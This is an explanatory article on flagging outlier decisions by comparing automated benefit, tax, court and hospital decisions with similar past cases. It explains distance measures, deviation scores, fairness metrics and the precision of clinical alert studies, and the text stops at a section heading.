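# Checking automated decisions against similar past cases, with human review of outliers

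## What is checked, and against what?

Checking decisions against similar past cases is a form of quality control for organisations that decide too many cases to look at each one twice. A computer program compares every new decision with the organisation's decisions in similar past cases. It sends the decisions that differ most to staff, who decide those cases again. Benefit offices, tax authorities, courts and hospitals all keep the case files needed for this comparison. The method matters most where software made the original decision, since the reassessment may be the only time a person looks at the case.

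*Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) studied automated decisions in four areas of Danish public administration between late 2019 and the end of 2020. In three of them (sickness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation for tax), software made 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions without a public servant taking part.

### The procedure from start to finish

In a hypothetical office, software decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and gets 2,000 of them wrong. Nobody there knows how many are wrong or which ones. The check is meant to find as many of these errors as possible without rereading all 100,000 files.

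The software grants or refuses a claim on the facts in the form: age, earnings, rent, household and health. A second program then searches the office's records for comparable cases, meaning past cases with similar recorded facts. It computes a deviation score, which measures how far the decision departs from the office's decisions in those cases. For example, if the office granted 95 of the 100 most similar past claims and the software refuses this one, the score is high. There are several formulas for the score, and the choice among them matters a good deal. The office sets a threshold, and any decision that scores above it gets a flag, which sends it to a person for reassessment. That person decides the case afresh and can change the outcome. The office then records what the reassessment found and uses it, for example, to correct a faulty rule in the software or to move the threshold.

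Danish property valuation comes close to this kind of check in practice. The authorities issue about 1.7 million valuation decisions a year. For each one, a machine-learning model uses more than 100 data points and compares the property with 15 others nearby. Before the valuation becomes final, another model compares it with a pool of properties in the same district, and a separate unit can have staff reassess either the single property or the whole pool. The scheme is expensive, and Roehl and Crompvoets trace it to a public scandal over wide gaps between the valuations of near neighbours. The authorities were still introducing the system during the fieldwork, so the study describes how the check works but does not report how many errors it caught. The hard part seems to be using the results of quality checks in later decisions, which the authorities had trouble doing in all four areas studied.

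The program compares a decision only with other decisions, whereas an ordinary auditor checks it against the law and the evidence. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) gives a practical reason for this approach and describes a program that applies it to doctors' orders for heart-surgery patients. Most hospital alert systems apply rules written by experts, which take a long time to write and cover only a small part of what can go wrong. A program that learns the usual pattern of care from old records can cover hundreds of drugs and laboratory tests at once. In one case, the program in the study flagged a missing order for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The patient had taken the drug before surgery and the hospital had ordered a week's supply, but nobody renewed the order when the stay ran longer.

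The same program also flagged a missing order for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots and is normally given after such an operation. The doctors were right not to order it, because the patient was going back to surgery for bleeding that would not stop. This was recorded only in the written progress notes, which the program had no access to. A high deviation score is only a reason to look at a decision.

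### Accuracy and consistency

A decision is accurate if the claimant gets what the law provides on the true facts. Decisions are consistent if similar cases get similar results. The program measures consistency and is meant to help find inaccurate decisions, so it is useful only to the extent that inconsistency indicates inaccuracy.

Consistency and accuracy can each occur without the other. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Vurderingsstyrelsens automatiske robotløsning førte til fejl* (2025), a statement by the Danish parliamentary ombudsman, gives an example of consistency without accuracy from the same Danish valuation agency. A software robot made errors about property tax or land tax in just under 700 cases, with no caseworker involved. If a program makes the same mistake in every case of a certain kind, those cases agree with one another, so comparing any one of them with the rest gives a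 low deviation score.

The opposite example comes from Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor who studied disability benefits in the United States, where administrative judges hear the claims of people whose first application failed. In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw (1980) describes the perennial marginal claimant, a semi-skilled man of 55 with high blood pressure and chronic back trouble. Disability is a matter of degree, but the judge must decide yes or no, and this man is so close to the legal line that either decision would be accurate. A judge who grants his claim and refuses the next one just like it has therefore made two accurate decisions that are inconsistent with each other.

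Consistency is also easy to create artificially. Mashaw imagines a quota requiring every judge to grant 35 per cent of claims a month, give or take five points. The differences between judges' grant rates would almost disappear, but no single award would be more correct. Mashaw also considers a grid that sorts claimants by age, physical capacity, education and work experience and assigns a fixed outcome to each combination. A claimant might then win at age 45 but lose at 44. Mashaw is less critical of the grid than one might expect, reasoning that if a case could be decided either way without error, the grid's outcome cannot be an error.

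Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) think a large disparity between judges can justify a targeted review, though they do not treat inconsistency as bad work in itself, since independent judges weighing complicated facts will always differ somewhat. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, they cite two disability judges in one hearing office with the same population of claimants. One granted 89 per cent of claims and the other 19 per cent. For both to be accurate throughout, at least 70 in every 100 claimants would need to have cases that could reasonably be decided either way, which is hard to believe.

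If the office granted half of the comparable past cases and refused the other half, a grant and a refusal depart equally from past decisions, and neither scores high. The check therefore flags departures from a settled pattern and leaves close calls alone. If Mashaw is right, effort should go to those departures, because an error does more social harm the further the claimant is from the legal line, while errors near the line do little harm and are costly to detect.

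Comparing outcomes does not detect faulty reasoning that leads to a correct decision. Ho and colleagues note that an adjudicator can reach the right result for the wrong reasons, for instance by misapplying two factors of a five-factor test in a case where the other three settle the matter. The outcome matches those of comparable cases, so the misunderstanding goes unnoticed and can cause an error in a later case.

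### An outlier decision is not an unusual case

A file can look odd because of its outcome or because of its facts, and most of the misunderstandings about this method come from confusing the two. An outlier decision has a high deviation score, which means the outcome is unusual for an ordinary case. For example, refusing a claim is an outlier decision if the office granted 95 of the 100 claims most like it. An unusual case has few or no true comparables, whatever the office decided. An example is a claim from someone who lives on a boat, receives part of her wages in food and fuel, and supports a brother abroad. There may be nothing wrong with the decision on her claim, but there is very little to compare it with.

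Hauskrecht and colleagues make the same distinction in medicine. Standard outlier detection looks for unusual data, such as the odd combination of symptoms in a patient with a rare disease, so it can flag a case that the doctor treated properly. Their method looks for a treatment that is unusual given the patient's condition. Treating a common disease in a way hardly any other doctor does may well be a mistake.

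A decision is hard to check when few past cases resemble it. *Evidence-based anomaly detection in clinical domains*, an early paper on the method, explains that good matches are often too few to support any statistical conclusion, while comparing a patient with all others, similar or not, can also lead to errors. In *Conditional Anomaly Detection Using Soft Harmonic Functions*, Valko, Valizadegan and colleagues (2011) call a case that lies far from all past ones an isolated point. The records hardly show what else anyone might have done in such a case, so there is little basis for calling the decision abnormal. Their program lowers its confidence for isolated points so that it does not flag them merely for being isolated. This spares staff many false alarms, but it also makes a wrong decision in an unusual case less likely to reach them.

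Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations.

| | Outcome matches the nearest past cases | Outcome departs from the nearest past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case, many comparables | No flag. The decision is probably right, unless the comparable cases contain the same error. | An outlier decision. The program flags it, and staff reassess it. |
| Unusual case, few or no true comparables | No flag. The software may have treated the claimant as an ordinary one and missed what was different. | The score means little. The departure may be an error, or exactly what the case required. |

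The method is designed only for cases in the upper right-hand cell. Cases in the lower left-hand cell are the most troubling because nothing in the file attracts attention. For example, the office's software might refuse the woman on the boat because she has no rent contract. If the most similar past cases are people without a rent contract whom it also refused, her case gets a low score.

An organisation can handle unusual cases separately. The Danish tax ministry has told Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, that staff at the valuation agency handle properties whose individual circumstances may affect the value. The ministry also said that a separate quality check covers valuations at risk of error, such as those that value the land alone above the whole property. Rigsrevisionen thought it was too early to judge how well these measures work.

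### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well the program flags wrong decisions. Precision is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong, which medical studies call the true alert rate. Recall is the share of all wrong decisions that the program flags.

Suppose the invented office sets its threshold so that the program flags 1,000 decisions a year, and staff find that 400 of them are wrong. Precision is 400 out of 1,000, or 40 per cent. Recall is 400 out of the 2,000 wrong decisions, or 20 per cent, and the other 1,600 go out unnoticed. That is still far better than chance, since 1,000 decisions picked at random would contain about 20 errors. If the office lowers the threshold until the program flags 5,000 decisions, of which 900 are wrong, recall rises to 45 per cent and precision drops to 18 per cent. Staff then read five times as many files to find just over twice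 as many errors.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because it only requires reassessing the flagged decisions. Measuring recall also requires knowing how many errors are among the unflagged decisions, which takes a random audit of decisions. The physicians who judged the program of Hauskrecht and colleagues saw only decisions it had flagged, so their verdicts measure its precision but not its recall. *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (Valko, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for a narrower task, finding patients at risk of a life-threatening reaction to heparin, and its detector outperformed the existing screening method.

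### From appeals to statistics

The idea of using statistics to control the quality of mass decisions predates any of this software. In June 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*, a recommendation for which Mashaw wrote the supporting report. ACUS asked agencies to develop standards for measuring the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of their decisions, apply them continuously, and use the results to improve. It also called for "statistical quality assurance reporting systems" detailed enough to distinguish types of case and to identify the unit, or where appropriate the individual, behind a decision. The recommendation did not include comparison with similar past cases, but it contributed the idea that an agency should look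 for its errors rather than wait for claimants to report them.

Waiting for claimants to report errors means relying on appeals, which Mashaw's report called "mysteriously selective". Ho and colleagues explain some of this selectivity. People appeal when they expect to win, and many with good claims never do because they have no lawyer or cannot afford the cost. Often only refusals can be appealed, so wrongful grants never come up. If half of the invented office's 2,000 errors are wrongful grants, appeals will reveal none of those 1,000. The absence of an appeal also doesn't show that a decision was sound, since one study of quality review found errors about as common in decisions that nobody appealed as in decisions generally. Appeals also do little to prevent the next mistake. By the early 2000s the US Social Security Administration had learned that its judges' cases kept coming back for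 much the same reasons, and that sending them back had done little to change how the judges decided.

ACUS renewed its advice in December 2021 with *Recommendation 2021-10*, which stresses that quality assurance, unlike an appeal system, is not primarily about correcting individual cases. Comparison with past cases can help correct individual decisions by prompting reassessments, and a run of similar reassessments points to a fault in the process. Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest in The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* that an agency that once had staff to check only a small sample might use artificial intelligence to put every decision through some form of continuous evaluation.

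Nearly all of this work concerned human decisions. The 1973 recommendation dealt with officials and judges, and the hospital programs checked doctors. Organisations now apply the method to decisions by software, as in Danish property valuation, but this changes what the comparison can find. One judge's peculiar mistake stands out against the decisions of colleagues who do not share it. A mistake built into a program stands out in this way only if someone or something else decided the past cases. Older decisions by staff, even flawed ones, give an office an independent standard for checking its software. Once the software has run for some years and decided most of the past cases, the office is comparing the software with itself.

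## How does a program measure departure from similar cases?

A program turns each case file into numbers, selects comparable past cases by some rule, and uses a formula to calculate a deviation score. The three common methods are nearest neighbours, conditional models and clustering. In all three, the arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which past cases count as similar. Changing that rule can turn the same refusal from an outlier into a routine decision.

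### From a file to a list of numbers

The program stores each case as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each number is a feature, such as the claimant's age, the monthly earnings, or a 1 for a household with children and a 0 for one without. Facts that change over time need several features. Hauskrecht and colleagues, for example, create a new vector for each heart-surgery patient every 24 hours. They represent each blood test with numerical results by 28 features, including the last value, the slope between the last two values, and the highest and lowest values so far. In *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*, an earlier account of the same work, Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues used 9,282 features for each patient on each day.

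The list of facts used to match cases has to leave out the decision and anything staff wrote because of it. Otherwise, the program matches refusals with other refusals, and every refusal looks normal. Even a field for the date of the refusal letter would cause this problem.

### Nearest neighbours

In this method the program measures how far the new case lies from every past case, takes the k closest ones, and counts how many of them had a different outcome. The usual starting point is the straight-line or Euclidean distance:

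d(x, z) = √[(x₁ − z₁)² + (x₂ − z₂)² + …]

Here x₁ is the first feature of the new case, z₁ is the same feature of the past case, and so on through the list. If m of the k neighbours had a different outcome, then

deviation score = m / k

Suppose the invented benefit office sets k at 20 and its software refuses a claim. The program finds the 20 nearest past claims, and the office approved 18 of them. The score is 18/20 = 0.90.

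Many programs use a smoothed version, (m + 1) / (k + 2), which here gives (18 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 0.86. Smoothing adds two imaginary neighbours, one approved and one refused. This changes the score little when there are 20 real neighbours, but a lot when there are very few. If the archive held only two comparable cases, both approved, the raw score for a refusal would be 1.00, higher than the 0.90 from 20 neighbours despite much weaker evidence. The smoothed score would be 3/4 = 0.75.

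The raw distance is rarely usable because it depends on the units. Suppose a claimant is 40 and earns 900 a month. One past claimant was 41 and earned 1,000, and another was 70 and earned 905. Under the formula above, the first is at a distance of 100 and the second at about 30, so the program would compare the claimant with the 70-year-old. Dividing each feature by its typical spread corrects this. With a spread of 15 years for age and 400 for earnings, the distances become 0.26 and 2.0, and the 41-year-old is the closer match.

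The choice of features can determine whether the program flags a decision. Suppose the program found those 20 neighbours by age, earnings, rent and household size. The law also bars anyone with savings above a certain limit, and this claimant is above it. Once the office adds savings to the features, the program finds a different 20 claims, of which the office approved only 3. The score for the refusal falls to 3/20 = 0.15, or 4/22 = 0.18 with smoothing. The refusal was correct, and the program had flagged it only because savings were missing from the features.

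Too many features cause the opposite problem. If the office adds the weekday of the application, the browser used and a dozen similar details, the 20 neighbours become nearly a random draw from the archive. If the office approves 60 per cent of all claims, the score for any refusal then drifts towards 0.60, and a plainly wrong refusal no longer stands out.

### How much the distance matters

There are ways to let the data set the distance. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for features that rise and fall together. Rent and household size do, so counting both in full would count much the same difference twice. In matrix form its square is

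r² = (x − z) Γ⁻¹ (x − z)ᵀ

where Γ is the table of variances and covariances of the features. A weighted version also multiplies each feature by a measure of how well it predicts the decision.

Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2026) tested these choices on doctors' decisions to treat pneumonia patients at home or in hospital, in *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains*, first presented in 2007. The archive held 2,287 patients. Three physicians reviewed 100 of the decisions and judged 23 anomalous, meaning that at least two reviewers disagreed with the decision or all three were unsure. The program estimated the probability of each decision with naive Bayes, a simple model that treats every fact as a separate piece of evidence. The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds and has a maximum of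 1. The area was 0.42 when the program learned from all other patients, 0.49 when it learned from the 40 nearest by Mahalanobis distance, and 0.60 with the weighted distance.

A more elaborate model in the same experiment reached 0.56 both with all patients and with only the 40 nearest by weighted distance. Selecting neighbours did not help, probably because 40 patients are too few to estimate the model's many parameters.

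Valko and colleagues used the same 100 decisions to compare four distances, counting only performance at thresholds where the program flags at most one in 20 sound decisions. On this measure, guessing scores 2.5 per cent and a perfect detector scores 100. With a method that gives closer patients more weight, the plain Euclidean distance with 40 neighbours scored 8.0 and the Mahalanobis distance 15.0. A learned distance, which the program adjusts until the nearest neighbours predict the decision as well as possible, scored highest, at 20.2. When the program used the distance only to select the 40 patients and then applied naive Bayes to them, all four distances scored between 16.4 and 17.6. An office that is unsure of its distance might therefore do better to weight all the selected neighbours equally. But the sample had only 23 anomalous decisions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

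The choice of k, the number of neighbours, is also a compromise. A small k makes the score vary more by chance, while a large k brings in cases that are not really comparable. Comparing with everyone, the extreme case, penalises small groups. If doctors routinely give a treatment to a small group of patients and hardly ever outside it, a comparison with all patients can make the routine treatment look abnormal.

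Nearest neighbours also perform badly when several wrong decisions lie close together, because each one then finds support in the others. Valko and colleagues deal with this by linking all the cases in a network, with stronger links between more similar cases, and letting information about outcomes spread along the links. They record each actual decision y as +1 or −1. The program then looks for inferred values ℓ that make the following sum as small as possible:

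c Σ (ℓᵢ − yᵢ)² + Σ wᵢⱼ (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)² + γ Σ ℓᵢ²

The first term keeps the inferred values near the actual decisions. The second pulls similar cases towards the same value, where wᵢⱼ is the similarity of cases i and j and the sum runs over all pairs. The third pulls every value towards zero, most strongly for cases with few links. The deviation score is the gap |ℓᵢ − yᵢ|. A small pocket of wrong refusals surrounded by approvals can now stand out, because approvals further away also affect the inferred values.

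A test of this method used three public data sets (wine quality, house prices and car fuel use) with 3 per cent of the labels switched at random. The method's scores matched the true degree of abnormality with 75, 71 and 73 per cent agreement, compared with 68, 44 and 61 per cent for weighted nearest neighbours.

### A conditional model

The second method replaces the search for neighbours with a statistical model. The office fits the model to its past cases, and the model then estimates how probable each possible decision is on a given set of facts. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of decision y given facts x, and the score is

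deviation score = 1 − P(y | x)

If the model estimates the probability of a refusal at 4 per cent, a refusal scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The nearest-neighbour score uses the same formula with a cruder estimate of the probability. In the worked example, the office had refused 2 of the 20 neighbours, so the estimate of P(refusal | facts) is 0.10 and a refusal scores 0.90.

Hauskrecht's group gives the example of a patient who has been on heparin for six days and whose platelet count is low and still falling. This may be a dangerous reaction to the drug, and doctors would normally order a particular blood test to confirm it. If the model has learned that they nearly always do so, not ordering the test is an improbable decision and gets a high score. Checking for omissions is also useful in a benefit office, where an error may be a supplement that the software never added.

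The group builds a separate model for each possible order, covering 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs. The model is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the past patients who got the order from those who did not. For a new patient it gives a number f(x), showing which side of the boundary the patient is on and how far from it. Hauskrecht and colleagues convert this number to a probability with an S-shaped curve:

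P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f(x) + B))

The program fits the constants A and B to past cases. With A = −2 and B = 0, for example, a patient exactly on the boundary gets a probability of 0.50 and a patient at f(x) = 1.5 gets 0.95. If the doctor did not place the order for the second patient, the score is 0.95. In the later version, Hauskrecht and colleagues dropped this curve because it sometimes produces probabilities that do not match real frequencies, and instead estimated the probability directly from the past patients' values of f(x) and the orders those patients got.

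Thousands of features are too many for one such model, so the program starts with the group of features that best predicts the order, such as everything about platelet counts. It adds other groups only if they improve the prediction, and considers at most 15. In the earlier study, the researchers also set aside the many models that predicted the doctors' orders poorly. A benefit office would be wise to do the same, because a low probability doesn't indicate an error if past decisions hardly follow from the recorded facts.

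Hospital records change from day to day, so the program scores each action against the patient's state before it and again against the state a day later, then keeps the lower score. An order that looked odd on Monday but makes sense given Tuesday's results does not trigger an alert. When expert physicians reviewed these alerts, they were more likely to find the higher-scoring ones useful.

When an office checks many kinds of decision, scores from different models are hard to compare, because a score of 0.90 may be common from one model and very rare from another. Valko and colleagues, who worked with 749 kinds of order, rescaled the scores for each kind to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which improved detection.

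A conditional model can make fuller use of a large archive than a comparison with the 20 nearest cases can, and it learns which facts matter, but its results are harder to explain. A member of staff can read the 20 nearest claims and see at once that two of them are not comparable. They can't check a probability of 4 per cent this way. An office could use the model to score decisions and still print the nearest past cases for the person who does the reassessment.

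### Clustering

The third method sorts the whole archive into groups first and then looks for odd outcomes within each group. The standard procedure, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns every case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the two steps until the groups settle. In doing so it reduces the total squared distance between cases and their centres:

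Σ ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖²

where μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of the group that case i belongs to. If group g contains n(g) past cases, and the office decided n(g, y) of them in the same way as the decision under review, then

deviation score = 1 − n(g, y) / n(g)

In a group of 400 claims of which the office approved 360, a refusal scores 1 − 40/400 = 0.90.

Staff can study the groups once, name them ("single pensioners in rented flats") and throw out those that make no sense. But all 40 refusals in that group get the same score, 0.90, so the office cannot tell which to read first. The score is also less reliable for a claim at the edge of a group, because the program compares it with claims on the far side of the group and ignores closer ones just outside it. Nearest neighbours seem better for checking single decisions, and clustering is more useful for getting to know an archive.

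### Comparing free text

A form records only some of what decides a case, and the rest is often in letters, medical reports or a judge's account of the facts. A program can turn a text into a vector as well. Document vectors, an older technique, come from a small neural network that learns to predict the words in each document, so that documents with similar wording end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

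cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A program can compare the wording of cases, or extract the legally relevant facts and compare those. An experiment in legal case inspection, the Chinese system for reviewing judges' finished work, tried both on 41,418 theft judgments in which human judges had set the sentences. The first version compared document vectors and also took the value of the stolen goods into account. The second used a model of how judges are supposed to decide, which the researchers drew from the theft article of the criminal code. A neural network extracted the model's features from each judgment: the value of the stolen goods and nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether the thief broke into a home, carried a weapon, had earlier convictions or gave himself up. Similarity was the share of the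 nine facts that matched, multiplied by the similarity of the values stolen.

Because a prison term is an amount, the deviation score was the average relative difference between the sentence and those in the K most similar cases. The researchers checked every judgment with a score above 1.0, an average difference of more than 100 per cent, against the law. The two versions together flagged 254 cases across all the values of K tried, from 10 to 100, and the researchers considered 157 of them irrational. With K at 20, the version based on legal facts flagged 110 of those 157, or 70 per cent.

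The study concludes that legal facts work better than wording, but the difference is only five cases. At its best setting, the text version caught 105 (84 per cent) of the 125 irrational sentences in its own sample. The 70 per cent figure is also not the true recall, because nobody looked for irrational sentences that both versions had missed. Perhaps the stronger argument for legal facts is that a reviewer can see which of the nine facts matched.

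Language models have since replaced document vectors. *ReaKase-8B* (2025), a paper on legal case retrieval, describes systems built on BERT, an earlier language model that takes only short passages, and newer ones that feed the case into a large language model and use its final internal state as the vector, called an embedding. The paper's own system has the model pick out the key components of a case before making the embedding, much as the theft experiment extracted legal facts.

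Novotna and Harasta (2025), in *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels*, compared the two generations on decisions of the Czech Constitutional Court. They trained a BERT model from scratch on the court's long decisions and tested it against a general embedding model from OpenAI. For each of 2,000 decisions, the program retrieved the ten nearest by cosine similarity. The researchers counted a retrieved decision as a match if it shared enough of the keywords that court staff had assigned. Matches made up 26 per cent of the retrieved decisions with the general model and 11 per cent with the BERT model. The true figures are probably higher, since staff assigned keywords inconsistently over the years and two similar decisions often share none. Comparing only the facts sections lowered the BERT model's figure to 7 per cent, although the researchers had expected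 this to work better because whole decisions mix many topics.

Even a good embedding measures what a text is about, and texts about the same thing can contradict each other. *CaseFacts* (2026) used a recent embedding model to compare statements from different legal cases and found that contradictory pairs were concentrated at similarities of about 0.7 and above. This is expected, because two statements can conflict only if they concern the same point. In a benefit claim, "she lives with her husband" and "she no longer lives with her husband" are nearly the same sentence, but one may defeat the claim and the other support it. Any fact that decides cases should therefore have its own feature.

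### Three methods on the same asylum decisions

In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) applied three kinds of analysis to AsyLex, an archive of the full text of 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. Human decision-makers decided all of the cases and granted protection in 27.1 per cent of them. The researchers compared whether the methods detect the same disparities between groups of cases. This is a broader question than whether a single decision is an outlier, but the methods are closely related to those above.

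The researchers first compared grant rates by recorded features such as year, city, judge and type of claimant. They then made an embedding of each full decision and sorted the embeddings into two clusters with k-means. Third, they trained models to predict the outcome, mainly a random forest, which combines many decision trees and shows how much each feature contributes. They repeated the analyses on 592 decisions by six judges, three who had refused every claim and three with high grant rates.

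| Disparity by | Grant rates by feature | Clustering of texts | Predicting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Found | Not found | Found |
| City of hearing | Found | Not found | Not found |
| Type of claimant | Found | Country of origin only | Not found |
| Judge | Found | Found | Not found |
| Legal ground for protection | Found | Found | Unclear |

The methods came closest to agreeing on the legal ground, although Barale and colleagues list it in one place as a disparity that prediction detected and in another call the same result inconclusive. The methods diverged on the other points. Judges' grant rates ran from 0 to 100 per cent, yet a random forest given only the judge's identity was right 73.2 per cent of the time, barely above the 72.9 per cent from always predicting refusal. Claims involving lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people succeeded 12.2 per cent of the time, against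 an average of 26.3 per cent, but claimants' characteristics contributed little to the predictions.

Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. A table of grant rates shows whether cities differ, while a random forest shows whether adding the city improves its predictions once it also has the judge, the date and the country of origin. These factors overlap. In the six-judge sample, for example, the strict judges heard a disproportionate number of the claims by women, minors and sexual minorities. A group's low grant rate may therefore result from which judges heard the claims, from the claims themselves, or from prejudice, and none of the three methods can distinguish these causes. Outcomes that differ by nationality or religion can also be lawful, because both are among the grounds for protection in refugee law.

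The clustering result is the most relevant to checking decisions. Grants made up 7.2 per cent of one cluster and 40.6 per cent of the other. The texts of the 59,000 cases included the reasons for each decision, and refusals tend to use the same language about credibility, so the program sorted the cases partly by outcome. Under the clustering formula, each of the about 1,700 grants in the first cluster would score 0.93, while no refusal could score above 0.41. A check built this way would mistakenly include the outcome among the facts, and would send staff many grants but no wrongful refusals. The study is good evidence against clustering whole decisions, but it did not test nearest neighbours on the facts alone.

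### Who decides what counts as similar?

Computer scientists know the underlying problem from the theory of individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it a mathematical form:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people, x and y, for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mx is the set of probabilities with which the system gives person x each possible outcome, and D measures how far two such sets differ. If two claimants are 0.1 apart and the system approves one with probability 0.8, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9.

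This condition is stricter than a low deviation score, which requires only that most of the comparable cases were decided the same way. Ordinary benefit software is deterministic, so it gives each outcome a probability of 0 or 1. For two claimants on either side of an income limit, those probabilities differ by 1, however close their incomes are. Any fixed limit therefore violates the condition unless the distance measure puts those two people at the maximum distance.

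Both depend on d, the measure of how similar two cases are, which the formula does not supply. Dwork and colleagues call justifying such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. China's Supreme People's Court has done something like this. It tells judges to look for cases similar in facts, issues and the application of law, according to China Justice Observer.

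*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that this understates the difficulty of the task. Similarity between people is "an essentially contested construct", and people who disagree about it are often disagreeing about what fairness requires. Similarity also depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who are very different but may have a similar risk of stroke. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) concludes that choosing a distance measure generally takes deep knowledge of the field.

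A program can learn the distance from past decisions, as the best pneumonia detector did. This worked well for catching slips by individual doctors, but a learned distance gives weight to whatever predicted past decisions, whether or not it should have. In the AsyLex study, the strongest predictor was the date of the hearing. If staff in a benefit office used to be harsher on claimants from one district, a program using a learned distance would weight the district heavily and compare those claimants mainly with each other, so their refusals would not appear unusual. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) calls learning a fairness measure from observed data "notoriously hard", because the mathematical question has no definite answer without further context.

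The alternative is to ask people which cases are similar. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes a method that asks a human arbiter a limited number of questions about who is similar to whom and extends the answers to new cases. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) collected human judgments on a task of predicting which defendants will reoffend and tried to learn people's similarity measures from those judgments. In a benefit office, experienced caseworkers could compare pairs of old claims with the outcomes hidden and mark which pairs deserve the same result. Their answers would also show how far they agree with one another.

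Communities can differ over which comparisons deserve protection and how large a gap is acceptable. Starting from this fact, Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, calculates how much a system's scores must move when the standard changes. Suppose the old standard lets two people's scores differ by 0.4 and the new one by only 0.1. Scores of 0 and 0.4 then have to move to 0.15 and 0.25, a shift of 0.15 each. Changing from the strict standard to the loose one requires no shift, since scores that meet the strict standard already meet the loose one. Declaring two cases similar can also constrain other pairs. If A must be treated much like B, and B much like C, then A and C cannot be treated very differently, even if nobody ever judged them similar. An office that declares a few more pairs of cases comparable may therefore commit itself to more equal treatment than it intended.

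## How often is a flagged decision wrong?

Researchers have tested the method most directly in hospitals, on doctors' decisions. Expert reviewers agreed with 25 to 85 per cent of the flags, depending on the study and the strength of the flag. A benefit office would probably see a figure near the lower end, because a smaller share of flags is correct when errors are rare. Researchers know much less about what share of wrong decisions the programs catch, because they have seldom checked the decisions that the programs did not flag.

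### Heart surgery and intensive care

The longest series of tests comes from the University of Pittsburgh. The project's web page, *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*, gives the main hypothesis that unusual decisions are medical errors "often enough to justify the alerting", which allows for false alarms.

In the heart-surgery study, Hauskrecht and colleagues trained their program on 2,878 patients from 2002 to 2004 and ran it on 1,608 patients from the next two years. The program looked for missing laboratory tests and medications, and for medications that the doctor continued when most doctors would have stopped them. It produced 4,870 candidate alerts, and the researchers chose 222 of them, on 100 patients, for review by 15 physicians. Three physicians judged each alert, and the researchers counted it as true if at least two found it useful.

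| Kind of alert | Alerts reviewed | Judged useful | Of these alerts, scores of 0.8 or more | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 101 | 66% | 70 | 73% |
| Medication continued | 66 | 49% | 19 | 53% |
| Missing medication | 55 | 40% | 10 | 50% |
| All | 222 | 55% | 99 | 66% |

The physicians would have acted on 51 per cent of the alerts. The share they found useful rose from 25 per cent for the weakest alerts to 66 per cent for the strongest, so a higher deviation score does indicate a more suspicious decision, but only loosely. A randomly chosen true alert has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

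Some of the rise also comes from the mix of alerts. Missing laboratory tests made up 70 of the 99 strongest alerts but only 31 of the other 123, and physicians liked that kind of alert best regardless of strength. They found 73 per cent of the strong laboratory alerts useful and 52 per cent of the rest. For the two kinds of medication alert together, the figures were 52 and 42 per cent, though only 29 of those alerts were strong. An office that checks several kinds of decision should therefore measure precision separately for each kind.

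The 55 per cent figure applies only to this sample, not to the alerts a ward would see. The researchers picked more high-scoring alerts so they could study strong anomalies closely. They also preferred patients with several alerts, which saved the reviewers reading time but may have favoured complicated cases.

The group then moved to a larger archive of 24,658 intensive-care stays. Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues, in *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, tied the number of alerts for each order to how often doctors normally place it:

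alert rate = 0.05 × normal order rate

For example, if doctors normally order a drug in 40 per cent of the daily records, the program may report it missing in at most 2 per cent of the records. Sixteen physicians judged 52 per cent of 400 alerts about missing orders to be true. The figure was 66 per cent for laboratory tests and 44 per cent for medications, close to the heart-surgery results.

These figures cover only the kinds of order that the program could predict well. The researchers built 1,297 models, one for each kind of order, and only 255, about one in five, predicted doctors' usual decisions accurately enough to be included in the test. With those 255 models, the researchers expected 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. In a unit with 20 patients, that means 11 to 19 alerts a day, about half of them false.

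In a fuller evaluation on the same archive, the group trained its models on 16,500 of the stays and tested them on the other 8,158. Eighteen intensive-care clinicians judged 240 alerts. True alert rates ranged from 44 to 71 per cent overall, 31 to 61 per cent for medications and 44 to 75 per cent for laboratory tests.

### Where the false alerts came from

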